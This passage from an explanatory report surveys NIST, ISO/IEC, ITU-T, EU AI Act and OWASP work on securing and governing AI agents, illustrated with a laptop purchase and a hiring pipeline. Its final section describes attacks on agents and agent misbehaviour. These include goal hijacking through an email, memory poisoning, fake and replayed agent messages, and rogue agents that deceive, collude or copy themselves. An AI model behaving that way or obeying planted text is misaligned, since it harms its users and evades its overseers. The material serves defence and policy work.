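NIST's approach is also a little broader than its method implies, because it covers some failures that don't involve an attacker. In the predictive AI outline's advice on impact analysis, NIST warns that small configuration changes can make a model less accurate. Its advice on denial of service, which normally concerns attackers who overload a system, includes preventing a system from overloading itself. A similar control could apply to two agents that keep sending the same task back and forth.

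On balance, security was a reasonable place to begin. NIST's decision to leave agents until the last volume is harder to defend, because agents can spend money and change records, while many predictive systems only advise. The agency may have wanted to test its method on a simpler technology first. But even if NIST keeps to its schedule, companies won't have a final agent overlay until sometime in 2027, and a further delay is likely because NIST missed its target for the first drafts.

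Companies might also mistake an overlay for proof that their agents are reliable. According to Digital Health Insights, the concept paper warns that the overlays won't be a comprehensive set of controls even for securing an enterprise. They would cover even less of what a buyer needs to know about whether a group of agents will make a purchase correctly.

NIST could address part of this gap within the project. It asked in its January outline for suggestions of new controls that SP 800-53 lacks, and it plans to take comments on later drafts. One candidate is a control that requires a company to test all the agents together on ordinary mistakes, such as a price that doesn't include tax, before letting them spend money. This control would have no attack number, but it would fit the catalogue's format, and an auditor could check whether the company had run the test. For the laptop purchase, the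 buyer would need a stand-in for the supplier's sales agent, and the test's usefulness would depend on how closely the stand-in matched the real agent.

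## What do ISO, IEC and ITU offer for agents?

ISO and IEC have general AI standards that a company can already apply to its agents, much as it can apply NIST's catalogue to any computer system. ITU has moved faster on documents specifically about agents, though most are still drafts.

### How the committees divide the work

SC 42, the AI subcommittee, has working groups on subjects such as basic concepts, data and trustworthiness. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), it also advises other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. Under the same joint committee, SC 27 writes standards for information security and privacy, and SC 7 writes them for software and systems engineering. SC 42 shares a working group on testing AI with SC 7 and has repeatedly set up a group to coordinate with SC 27.

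In the laptop-buying example, SC 42's standards cover how the company assesses its AI agents, SC 27's cover how it protects its bank credentials, and SC 7's cover how it tests the ordinary software that connects the agents. None of the three clearly covers the tax misunderstanding, because it arose between agents that each did a reasonable job.

ITU-T, the part of ITU that writes standards, works through study groups whose members include governments and companies. It calls its standards Recommendations. Study Group 17 (SG17) handles security. SG21 handles multimedia and writes ITU-T's general standards for AI agents. SG20 works on the internet of things, and in January it told SG21 about a new project on "Agentic Artificial Intelligence of Things" (ITU-T, *LS/i on the initiation of a new work item*, 2026).

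### Which systems count as agents?

ISO/IEC 22989 is a vocabulary, so it doesn't by itself require the laptop buyer to do anything. Besides broadly defining an AI agent, it defines an AI system as, roughly, an engineered system that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that people set. This second definition could describe each of the buyer's three agents or all three together.

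The vocabulary also uses "autonomous" only for systems that can change their own goal or intended use without outside control. The purchasing agent can choose a supplier but can't decide to buy furniture instead of laptops, so by this definition it isn't autonomous.

ITU-T uses the word differently. Its *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a letter to the internet standards bodies, defines an agent as an "autonomous software entity" that interprets goals and acts for users, often by calling tools or other agents. The agent's behaviour must come from model-based reasoning, typically by a language model. This covers the purchasing agent but not a thermostat. A contract that bans "autonomous agents" from spending money could therefore allow or forbid the laptop purchase, depending on whose definition it uses.

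ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has an opportunity to update its terms. In its *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the committee planned an expert review of the vocabulary 18 months before the formal review in 2027. *Information technology*, an entry in the project list of the German standards body DIN, gives October 26, 2025 as the start date of a second amendment. The entry doesn't describe the amendment's scope, so it doesn't show whether the definition of an agent will change.

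### What a certificate would require

ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, came out in 2023, but SC 42 approved its project plan in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

To comply, the laptop buyer would have to decide which of its activities the management system covers, set a policy for AI and assign responsibilities. It would then assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and choose controls. It would have to compare its choices with the 38 controls listed in an annex and justify any it leaves out. Several of these controls are useful for agents, such as testing a system before use, monitoring it afterwards and keeping event logs at least while it is running. The company would also have to audit itself regularly and correct the problems it finds.

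The standard lets the company choose its tests. The buyer could treat its agents as three AI systems, test each one on prices that include tax, and record that all three passed. It could also treat them as one system and test a whole purchase from quote to payment. Both approaches seem compatible with the standard, but only the second is likely to catch the $19,200 overspend.

It is also unclear how far the standard applies beyond the buyer's own agents. One control requires the buyer to have a process for ensuring that suppliers' products and services fit its approach to responsible AI. This plainly covers the supplier of the buyer's AI model, but it may not cover a laptop seller that uses an AI agent to negotiate, because the buyer is buying laptops, not the seller's AI.

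### Estimating risks and effects

Two further standards explain how to do the assessments. Both consist of guidance, so a company can't get a certificate for following them.

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, to AI. To follow it, the buyer would identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious it is, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and reduce it if not. If one purchase in 50 involves a quote that leaves out tax, and each such mistake costs $19,200, the expected loss is $384 per purchase, so a $5 check that catches most of these mistakes is worthwhile.

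The guidance doesn't supply the probabilities, which are the difficult part for groups of agents. If many of the agents' errors come from a shared weakness, a risk assessor who treats them as independent will greatly underestimate how often all the agents miss the same overcharge. An annex to the standard lists sources of risk such as complex environments, the level of automation and machine learning itself, but has no heading for interaction among agents. An assessor who follows the list could easily overlook the shared weakness.

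ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) covers assessing an AI system's effects on individuals and society. It recommends describing the system and its intended use, identifying the people it could affect, and recording likely benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse. It also covers when to do an assessment and when to repeat it. For the laptop buyer, the people affected include employees who need computers and small suppliers that want the order. Agents in the Magentic Marketplace experiments favoured the first offer. If the purchasing agent does the same, a supplier with a slow sales agent could lose business despite having a better price, and an assessment that looked only at the buyer's staff would miss this.

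However, each company assesses its own systems. If agents for fifty buyers together cause a shortage, every buyer could honestly report that its own purchase had little effect on the market, because the standard doesn't give buyers access to each other's data.

### Event logs

SC 42 is also writing ISO/IEC 24970, on logging events in AI systems. The committee revised the document's scope in October 2024. It now covers common logging capabilities and an *information model*, which describes what a log records and how the records relate. The document is to contain requirements as well as guidance.

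This could help with group failures that leave no error message. To explain the overspend, an investigator would need to find the handoff where the words "before tax" dropped out. A log of each agent's inputs and outputs would show this, but connecting the entries would also take something like MCP's tracking IDs. SC 42's scope statement refers to events in AI systems but doesn't mention links between agents or between companies. An information model that included those links would be far more useful to the buyer than three separate logs in the same format.

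### New work at ISO and IEC

SC 42's parent committee met in São Paulo from May 4 to 8, 2026. The published highlights include no group or decision on agents, though they list groups on the metaverse and on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). The committee ordered a survey of its groups and of national bodies about future subjects for standards, for which agents are an obvious candidate. The survey was set to run from June 29 to August 21.

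SC 42 had met in Singapore two weeks earlier. Its agenda included ISO/IEC 42119-8, which EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes as the first international standard for testing generative AI systems. The title of Digital Policy Alert's *International standard on quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems* (2026) describes a narrower subject. An agent also turns prompts into text, but the buyer's loss came from a payment, so testing text quality alone would not be enough.

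ISO's August list of proposals (ISO, 2026) includes one with "agent" in its title, ISO/NP 26983, *Distributed Ledger technology — Governance Framework for Managing Agent Trustworthiness*. It comes from TC 307, ISO's blockchain committee, and its ballot was due to close on October 30. The title doesn't make clear what kind of agent the committee means.

The August list contains no new SC 42 proposals, but it covers only one month. SC 42 could have earlier projects on agents or on agent "harnesses", the software that gives a model its tools and memory.

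### ITU's published agent standards

ITU-T published its first general standard for current AI agents, F.748.46, in March 2025. ITU-T's *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2025) presents the standard as a way to help companies understand agents and build products with them. It sets requirements and evaluation methods for four abilities: perception and cognition, planning, memory, and execution. The laptop buyer could use it to check whether the purchasing agent makes sensible plans. ITU-T notes that F.748.46 mainly concerns individual agents, while a report from ETSI covers groups of agents that work together in telephone networks.

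The second standard, F.748.93, *Framework and Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability*, deals directly with communication. An earlier ITU report, *AI Standards for Global Impact*, had warned that multi-agent systems still lacked normative frameworks for interoperability. ITU-T's *Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025) justifies the project on the grounds that agents on different platforms communicate in incompatible ways and interpret the same content differently, which makes them expensive to connect. The Chinese companies Ant Group, Huawei, Alibaba and ZTE supported the work.

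ITU-T registered the project on November 17, 2025, with a target of December 2027, and approved the standard on August 29, 2026. Nine months is very fast for a formal standard; ISO usually allows three years. One reason for the speed is ITU-T's "alternative" approval process. Once a study group consents to a text, members have four weeks to comment, and the text can become a Recommendation without another meeting if nobody raises a substantial objection.

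The fast pace may have left other groups less time to contribute. SG21 had written to SG17, the security group, about the standard. On August 8, three weeks before approval, the Ukrainian company Management Company Elixir submitted a draft of SG17's reply, *Proposed reply to SG21 liaison statement on Recommendation ITU-T F.748.93* (2026).

ITU's *AI Agents* says the interoperability project provides "unified task and message objects" that agents can use to find tasks and communicate. The short description doesn't mention A2A, which already has tasks and messages and is supported by many more companies. If the two designs differ, a supplier that follows F.748.93 will need translation software to deal with a buyer that uses A2A. If they match, the Recommendation could give A2A's approach a formal status that some governments prefer when they buy software.

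The same page lists F.RF-AIAC-FM, a project on collaboration among agents. It covers a control system and technical architecture for groups of agents that handle complex tasks, so it is closer to orchestration than either published standard.

### Twenty-five security projects

SG17 has by far the longest list of agent projects. It had 25 in June 2026, including 17 that it started at that month's meeting, and it approved none of the 25 there. The most advanced is X.2211, on security requirements for AI systems in general. SG17 "determined" this text in June, meaning it judged the draft ready for the traditional approval process, in which it consults governments before a final decision at a later meeting.

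The table shows five of the new projects, with scopes from the letter to the internet standards bodies.

| Project | Matter | Scope | Possible use in the laptop purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.sg-AIAof | Orchestration | Security guidelines for orchestration frameworks in the cloud, with responsibilities for each layer | Settle whether the buyer or its cloud provider must protect the purchasing agent's instructions |
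| X.S-AIAI | Communication | Threats when an agent calls another agent or a tool, and a standard workflow for such calls | Check the quote-gathering agent's report before acting on it |
| XSTR.atcp | Communication | Signed trust scores that agents exchange, and procedures for combining them | Decide how far to rely on an unfamiliar sales agent |
| XSTR.aam | Delegation | A signed declaration of an agent's identity, purpose and limits, with checks on the delegation chain | Show the supplier that an agent may request quotes but not buy |
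| XSTR.magAI-behavior | Group failure | Controls for emergent, misaligned and conflicting behaviour in systems of one or more agents | Limit the harm when agents pursue different goals |

The orchestration project is about security, so it probably won't help the buyer decide whether to tell the quote-gathering agent about the $240,000 ceiling.

Combining agents' trust scores correctly would require knowing which models the agents run on and how they depend on one another, and companies may not want to reveal either. Suppose three agents each have a score of 0.95, meaning that each does its job correctly 95% of the time. If they run on the same model, their mistakes will tend to coincide, so they can be more reliable as a chain but less reliable as a panel of reviewers than three independent agents with the same scores.

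The project on group behaviour starts from a mathematical correspondence between one system that weighs several criteria and a group that has to combine its members' preferences. Each criterion acts like a voter. Suppose a purchasing agent ranks suppliers A, B and C in three ways:

- by price: A, B, C
- by delivery time: B, C, A
- by reliability: C, A, B

A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so majority rule produces no winner. The same would happen if three agents with these preferences voted. This similarity gives SG17 a reason to look for controls that work both for conflicting goals inside one agent and for conflict among several. The similarity is less useful when agents share a goal but misunderstand each other, as they did about the tax.

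SG17 hasn't settled what kind of documents some of these will be. The letter describes the contents of XSTR.atcp and XSTR.aam as normative, but SG17 uses the prefix "XSTR" for technical reports, which its chair calls non-normative in *Industry Engagement Status by ITU-T SG17* (Taddei, 2026). A project on decentralised identity for agents appears as a technical report in the letter and as a Recommendation in ITU-T's *Executive Summary* (2026) of the June meeting. The choice determines whether suppliers can claim to conform to these documents.

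Many of these projects may also change or merge. SG17 accepted 71 of the 78 proposals for new work on all subjects at its June meeting, so acceptance doesn't show that members agree on a solution. At least four of the agent projects it added in June concern identity. One defines a data model, two use decentralised identity systems, and another proposes an identity framework suited to telephone companies. A company wanting to follow ITU-T on agent identity would have trouble choosing among them, especially if its software already uses OAuth.

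### The trust report and the focus group

One of the older projects is a technical report titled *Landscape of trust framework for Agentic AI*. ETRI, a South Korean research institute, proposed it in *Proposal for a new work item XSTR.ltf-AAI* (2025), and SG17 informed SC 42 in December 2025 through ITU-T's liaison statement, *LS/o on new work item of TR.ltf-AAI* (2025). The report was still in development in June. ITU-T restricts the proposal and the liaison statement to account holders and publicly lists only the report's title, so outsiders can't tell which trust frameworks it will cover.

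On July 9, 2026, ITU launched the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, which is also open to organisations that aren't ITU members. Its terms of reference treat trust as something that can change while an agent is working. ITU wants the group to study how to establish trust, keep evaluating it from an agent's behaviour, and withdraw it. Under such a scheme, a supplier might accept the quote-gathering agent's credentials, then suspend it later that day after it sends hundreds of contradictory requests.

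The proposed studies include delegation and agents that make payments, with attention to work by Mastercard and Visa. Work on both topics would be useful to the laptop buyer. But agent protocols and AI governance are outside the group's scope, so it could describe how a supplier should decide whether to trust an agent without settling how the supplier and the agent exchange the evidence for that decision.

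The focus group does preparatory work for standards but doesn't approve them. ITU planned the group's first meeting for November in Paris and its second for January 19, 2027, the day before SG17's next full meeting begins in Geneva. Any proposal from the group would then have to become a project in a study group or another standards body. For the next year or two, a buyer that needs to show suppliers what its agents may do will have to rely on OAuth and private agreements.

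## Do the European standards for the AI Act cover agents?

The European Union's AI Act gives companies a legal incentive to follow standards, which ISO and ITU can't do by themselves. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and puts its strictest duties on *high-risk* AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of its purpose. Annex III lists these purposes in eight areas, including education, policing and employment. The list includes recruiting people but not buying laptops.

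Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for a payroll clerk job. A screening agent from one supplier removes applicants who don't meet the requirements and sends summaries of the remaining 80 to a ranking agent from another supplier. A scheduling agent from a third supplier then invites the top ten to interviews.

One applicant worked in payroll for six years, took parental leave, and has worked for one year since. The screening agent counts only experience since the last break and reports "1 year", which meets the minimum. The ranking agent treats that figure as total experience and ranks the applicant below people with three years. Each agent is correct by its own definition of experience, but together they disadvantage parents who took leave.

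### From a legal duty to a standard

Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, for example, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act states these duties in general terms. CEN and CENELEC's *From Policy to Practice* (2026) describes the division of labour: legislation sets mandatory goals, and voluntary standards explain how to reach them. For the AI Act, this takes five steps:

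1. *Request.* The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request, numbered M/613, for standards on the Act's duties.
2. *Drafting.* Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. More than 1,000 experts contribute.
3. *Enquiry.* National standards bodies collect public comments and vote.
4. *Publication.* CEN and CENELEC normally hold another vote first, but they plan to skip it for six of the most delayed drafts if the enquiry vote is positive.
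5. *Citation.* The Commission checks that the standard fits the Act and cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Citation makes the text a harmonised standard, and a provider that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*. The presumption covers only the duties the standard addresses, and authorities can overturn it with evidence that the system falls short.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a *conformity assessment*, which shows that the system meets the requirements. A provider of hiring software can do this itself, because outside assessment under Annex III is only for biometric systems. If the provider doesn't test the three agents together, quite possibly nobody will.

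The duties were due to apply to hiring systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, including those used in employment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish its work.

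Other parts of the Act already apply. Its prohibitions took effect in February 2025. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, so the scheduling agent generally can't pose as a human recruiter.

### The main drafts

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the drafts as they stood in January. CYS, the Cypriot standards body, later listed two of them as open for public comment. The table combines the two sources.

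| Draft | Subject | Latest confirmed stage | Possible use in the hiring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | Completed public enquiry in January 2026 | Decide who checks the whole process after a supplier updates its agent |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry until July 11, 2026 | Look for ways the agents could discriminate |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Working draft in early 2026 | Show a recruiter why the ranking agent put someone last |
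| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Working draft in early 2026 | Measure how often the agents reject qualified people |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry until July 11, 2026 | Stop an applicant from planting instructions in a CV |

Providers need several of these standards at once because the drafts depend on one another. For example, the quality management draft, prEN 18286, requires a provider to identify its legal duties and choose a way to meet each one, but the methods are mostly in the other drafts. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't replace prEN 18286, partly because, according to Nannini and colleagues, the ISO standard focuses on risks to the organisation rather than to people outside it.

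CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the delayed drafts in the last quarter of 2026. Nannini and colleagues expect the EU's separate cybersecurity standards to take legal effect 6 to 12 months after publication. If the AI standards take as long, even those published in December 2026 might not take legal effect until around the time the hiring duties begin.

### What the drafts require of agents

Neither the Act nor the draft standards treat agents as a separate category. None of the AI Act standards that Nannini and colleagues list is specific to agents, although the revision of ISO/IEC 22989 may at least define them better.

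Most of the January drafts were confidential, so Nannini and colleagues base much of their analysis on what the Act would require such standards to contain. Their account is therefore better evidence of the drafts' scope than of their exact requirements. They expect the drafts to address agents in three main ways.

The risk management draft requires a provider to consider how autonomous and adaptable its system is. The hiring system's provider would have to specify, for instance, whether the screening agent can reject applicants without asking a recruiter.

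The cybersecurity draft covers what an agent can access. Nannini and colleagues argue that an instruction such as "do not delete files" isn't a security control because the model may not follow it, so the software around the model should make the forbidden action impossible. Under least privilege, which NIST's catalogue also requires, the scheduling agent should be able to open calendars but not applicants' medical information.

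The draft on human oversight has the hardest task. In the hiring example, a recruiter sees ten names but not the figure "1 year" that kept another applicant from getting an interview. The Act requires effective oversight, but Nannini and colleagues find no validated method for judging whether a person can effectively oversee a chain of agents whose intermediate results nobody sees. Reviewing decisions afterwards also does little if the screening agent has already sent the rejections.

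JTC 21's international work doesn't fill this gap. ISO/IEC 42105, a guidance document on human oversight that entered its enquiry ballot in November 2025, assumes that a person reviews separate outputs from one clearly bounded system. Another project, prEN ISO/IEC 42102, classifies AI capabilities. CENELEC's *Enquiries and votes* (2026) lists the project's enquiry for June 18. A list of what each agent can do would help the employer choose agents, but it wouldn't show that two of them count experience differently.

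Nannini and colleagues identify three subjects that the draft standards don't cover: agents that delegate to other agents, memory that changes an agent's behaviour over time, and agents that find and use new tools while running. They also compare the drafts with five categories of attack on agents from the security literature, and conclude that the drafts substantively address only two. The other three include attacks that spread through communication between agents. A provider could follow every standard and still have no presumption of conformity for these risks.

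### ETSI's security standards

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is already a finished European standard. ETSI describes it as 13 principles across five stages: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The principles address threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Connecting an agent to another supplier's agent isn't a separate stage, though a company could treat it as part of deployment or maintenance.

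EN 304 223 grew out of a British code of practice and isn't one of the standards JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act. Following it doesn't by itself give a presumption of conformity with the Act, so the ranking agent's supplier would still have to meet the Act's cybersecurity duty through prEN 18282 or some other method. Nannini and colleagues found no official document comparing the two standards. However, Cadzow (2025) lists an ETSI report that compares the standards the Act needs with ETSI's work plan.

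ETSI has written about groups of agents in telephone networks, but its working group on web browsers agreed to exclude browsers with built-in AI agents from a draft standard. The standard, EN 304 617, is being written for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. According to Nannini and colleagues, the technology is changing too fast, and there is too little experience with it, for a standard to reflect established good practice. That is a reasonable argument against setting technical details early, but recruiters can use such browsers to research applicants in the meantime.

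### One system or several?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address the hiring example fairly directly. If the combined purpose or joint output of several AI systems materially influences a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as a single system when deciding whether they are high-risk. The guidelines explicitly apply this to linked agents. A company therefore can't avoid the duties by dividing a hiring system into small, harmless-looking parts.

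The screening and ranking agents would be high-risk even if sold separately, because filtering applications and evaluating candidates are both on the Annex III list. Having a recruiter make the final choice doesn't change that. The scheduling agent's classification is less clear. The Act exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, and offering free interview times sounds like one.

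The draft guidelines are inconsistent about this exemption. One paragraph denies it to systems that form part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Another keeps it for procedural functions that are genuinely separable and don't materially influence how someone handles an individual case. The second rule is more sensible. It would probably exempt a scheduling agent that only books the ten interviews, but not one that drops candidates who fail to reply within a day, because that agent helps decide who gets the job.

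Classifying the agents as one system doesn't determine how many conformity assessments they need. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an orchestrator with three specialist agents could be one system or four, depending on whether companies sell the specialists separately or use them only as internal parts. In the hiring example, the screening and ranking suppliers would each assess their own product, and someone would also have to assess the combination. Only the combined assessment is likely to reveal the disagreement about experience.

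### Who is the provider, and of what?

Under Article 25 of the Act, even a company that has built nothing becomes a provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The table applies these rules to the combined hiring system.

| Arrangement | Likely provider of the combination |
|---|---|
| A software company sells all three agents as one product under its name | The software company |
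| The employer connects the agents itself and puts the result into use under its own name | The employer |
| The employer uses a document-sorting agent to rank people, although its supplier clearly excludes hiring | The employer |
| The ranking agent finds a scheduling agent online and starts using it | Unclear |

A small employer might fall in the second row and have duties it assumed its suppliers would have. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may matter more for groups of agents than the guidelines on classification.

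A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Suppose the ranking agent's supplier advertises it as able to rank "anything, from sales leads to job applicants". Forbidding its use for hiring in the terms of service wouldn't remove hiring from its intended purpose, because the Commission looks at the overall presentation. If the supplier describes a broadly useful agent and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission considers those uses part of its intended purpose.

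The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The hiring system's provider could use such an agreement to make the screening supplier define "experience". This works when companies choose their suppliers in advance, but there may be no contract when an agent picks another agent from an online directory while running.

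### Adding a fourth agent

Now suppose the employer adds an agent that searches social media for warning signs about the ten finalists. A change is a *substantial modification* if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Adding the agent would almost certainly qualify unless the provider had assessed it beforehand, because the agent uses new personal data and could discriminate in new ways. Whoever added it would become the provider of the modified system and need a new assessment.

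Replacing the scheduling agent with one that does the same job probably wouldn't count. An update to the ranking agent's model is harder to judge. If its supplier tests the update without the other agents and finds no problem, the employer may not know about it, yet the new model could interpret the screening agent's summaries differently.

Nannini and colleagues recommend recording each agent's tools, memory and rules at regular intervals and comparing its behaviour with what the provider originally assessed. The provider can't test every possibility in advance, because an agent that chooses among ten tools at each of six steps can take up to a million routes. Gradual change also fits poorly with EU product law, which developed around separate events such as software updates. If an agent's memory slowly changes how it ranks people, there may be no specific day when anyone modified it.

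The Act gives companies a reason not to change older systems. If a system was on the market before a cut-off date, the high-risk duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer that bought its agents early might therefore put off a useful change, such as giving them a shared definition of experience, to avoid triggering the duties.

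### Does the Act already cover agents?

The European Commission considers the AI Act's existing definitions sufficient to cover agents. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Future Society, a nonprofit, published a similar analysis as *Ahead of the Curve*, which divides responsibility among the companies that supply models, build agents and use them. Staes-Polet (2025) presented this analysis in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*.

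The hiring example supports this view. The employer doesn't need a special rule for agents to know that ranking applicants is high-risk, or that someone must check for discrimination. General duties also stay relevant longer than detailed ones. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider that can't trace changes in a high-risk agent's behaviour can't meet the Act's requirements, and so can't lawfully put it on the EU market. If they are right, companies must still comply with the Act where standards are missing, even though it is harder to do so.

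Critics mostly accept that the Act applies to agents, but doubt that it assigns responsibility for what happens when they interact. In *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati discuss harms that arise from interaction even when no single model's output is harmful. They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges this kind of risk but doesn't explain how to reduce it or whether model providers are responsible for it. Both work at The Future Society, which, according to Nannini and colleagues, predicted in a report that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

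Defenders of the Act can point to Article 72, which requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, including their interaction with other AI systems. In hiring, where the employer can choose its suppliers, another good solution is to buy only from a company that agrees to act as provider for all three agents. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* concentrates on the harder case of agents that interact across company boundaries, where no single provider controls the whole system. The monitoring duty helps little there, because the Act gives a provider no way to make an unknown agent's operator share information.

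On balance, the Act covers the hiring system, but the draft standards would give its provider little help in finding the error about parental leave. The Commission could clarify who is responsible without changing the law. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026. They won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (DLA Piper, 2026). The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

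Better standards for high-risk systems would still not cover most dealings between companies' agents. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, software for comparing bids doesn't become high-risk just because a bidder might be self-employed, as long as it evaluates the bid and not the person. The laptop buyer's agents therefore fall outside the high-risk duties, and so do sales agents that learn to keep prices high.

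## What do industry security frameworks say about groups of agents?

A company whose agents fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties still has to decide how to protect them. Much of the published advice on groups of agents comes from industry security organizations. OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common flaws in web applications, lists ten risks for AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, promotes a method called MAESTRO for finding threats in a particular system. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) publishes design principles and guidance on agent identity.

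### How a threat list differs from a standard

A *threat list* names things that can go wrong and suggests safeguards. A *threat-modelling method* is a procedure for working out which threats apply to a particular system. A standard that a laboratory can test against also needs a pass condition.

Suppose someone alters a supplier's quote on its way to the laptop buyer. A threat list would recommend signing messages, and a threat model would show where quotes enter the company. A testable requirement might be that the quote-gathering agent rejects every quote whose signature doesn't match the supplier's key. A laboratory could then send the agent 1,000 altered quotes and count how many it accepts.

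The *Overview* of an online playbook for MAESTRO states that the method "is not a compliance framework", and CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* makes the same point about OWASP's lists. Two competent teams can therefore use MAESTRO to model the same system and find different threats without either breaking a rule. A company can still use its MAESTRO results in the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

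*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced an "adoption challenge" that offers recognition and certification to companies that apply its list of ten risks. Without pass conditions, a certificate would probably show that a company had considered the risks, but not that its agents could withstand them.

### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP (2025) published the list in December 2025 with help from more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. The table's definitions come from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the project's leaders. Its incidents are the ones that Sotiropoulos and colleagues named at the launch.

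| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Text that an agent reads redirects it to an attacker's goal | EchoLeak, which used an email to make Microsoft's Copilot leak data |
| ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent inherits more authority than it should have | None |
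| ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An agent relies on a tool or another agent that someone has tampered with | An attack through a GitHub tool for MCP |
| ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution | An agent writes or runs unsafe code | Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent |
| ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in an agent's memory distorts its later work | An attack on Gemini's memory |
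| ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or resend messages between agents | None |
| ASI08, Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through several agents | None |
| ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because an agent sounds confident | None |
| ASI10, Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts like a dishonest insider | A coding agent from Replit |

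ASI07 concerns agents that exchange plans and results without checking who sent a message or whether anyone has changed it. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker copies a genuine A2A agent's published description and uses it to register a fake agent. Other agents accept the fake and send it instructions, which the attacker can read or change. In the laptop purchase, a fake sales agent could collect the buyer's requirements and return a false quote.

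The main safeguards are signed messages and mutual authentication, in which each agent proves its identity to the other. A signature alone doesn't stop a *replay*, in which an attacker resends a genuine message. A resent payment instruction still has a valid signature, so the payment agent must also recognise instructions it has already carried out. Aikido, a security company, includes replay protection in its summary of the entry.

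The definition of ASI07 also mentions a lack of *semantic validation*, which means checking that a message's content makes sense. This is the part most relevant to the $19,200 overspend, where every message was genuine. A semantic check could test whether the $1,200 price included tax. However, Sotiropoulos recommends signatures and authentication to protect messages between agents, and these can't show whether a price includes tax.

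ASI08 covers faults that spread, whether or not an attacker caused them. Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson from another security company, explains that the entry is defined by how a fault spreads rather than where it began. In Sotiropoulos's example, one of the agents defending a company's network mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. The other agents trust the alert, shut down services and disconnect parts of the network, causing an outage even though nobody attacked the company.

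PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* describes several common patterns. In one, a planning agent orders an unsafe step and another agent carries it out automatically. In another, a false entry in an agent's memory keeps influencing plans after its source is gone. The overspend follows the first pattern, because the purchasing agent approved the order and the payment agent paid for it.

Sotiropoulos recommends containing cascades by limiting how fast agents can act and separating them so that a fault can't reach them all. These measures would work better against a hundred mistaken payments than against a single one of $259,200, which wouldn't exceed any rate limit, so the buyer would still need a check on the total.

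ASI10 covers agents that drift from their purpose, deceive people, collude or copy themselves. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, an intrusion may start this behaviour, but the entry concerns what the agent does afterwards. Snyk's *Rogue agents* adds that each action can look reasonable even when the overall pattern is harmful, so controls that check one action at a time may miss the pattern. The Gradient Institute's inventory agent, which placed a series of $9,999 orders, would also pass such checks, although it was pursuing exactly the goal its designers gave it.

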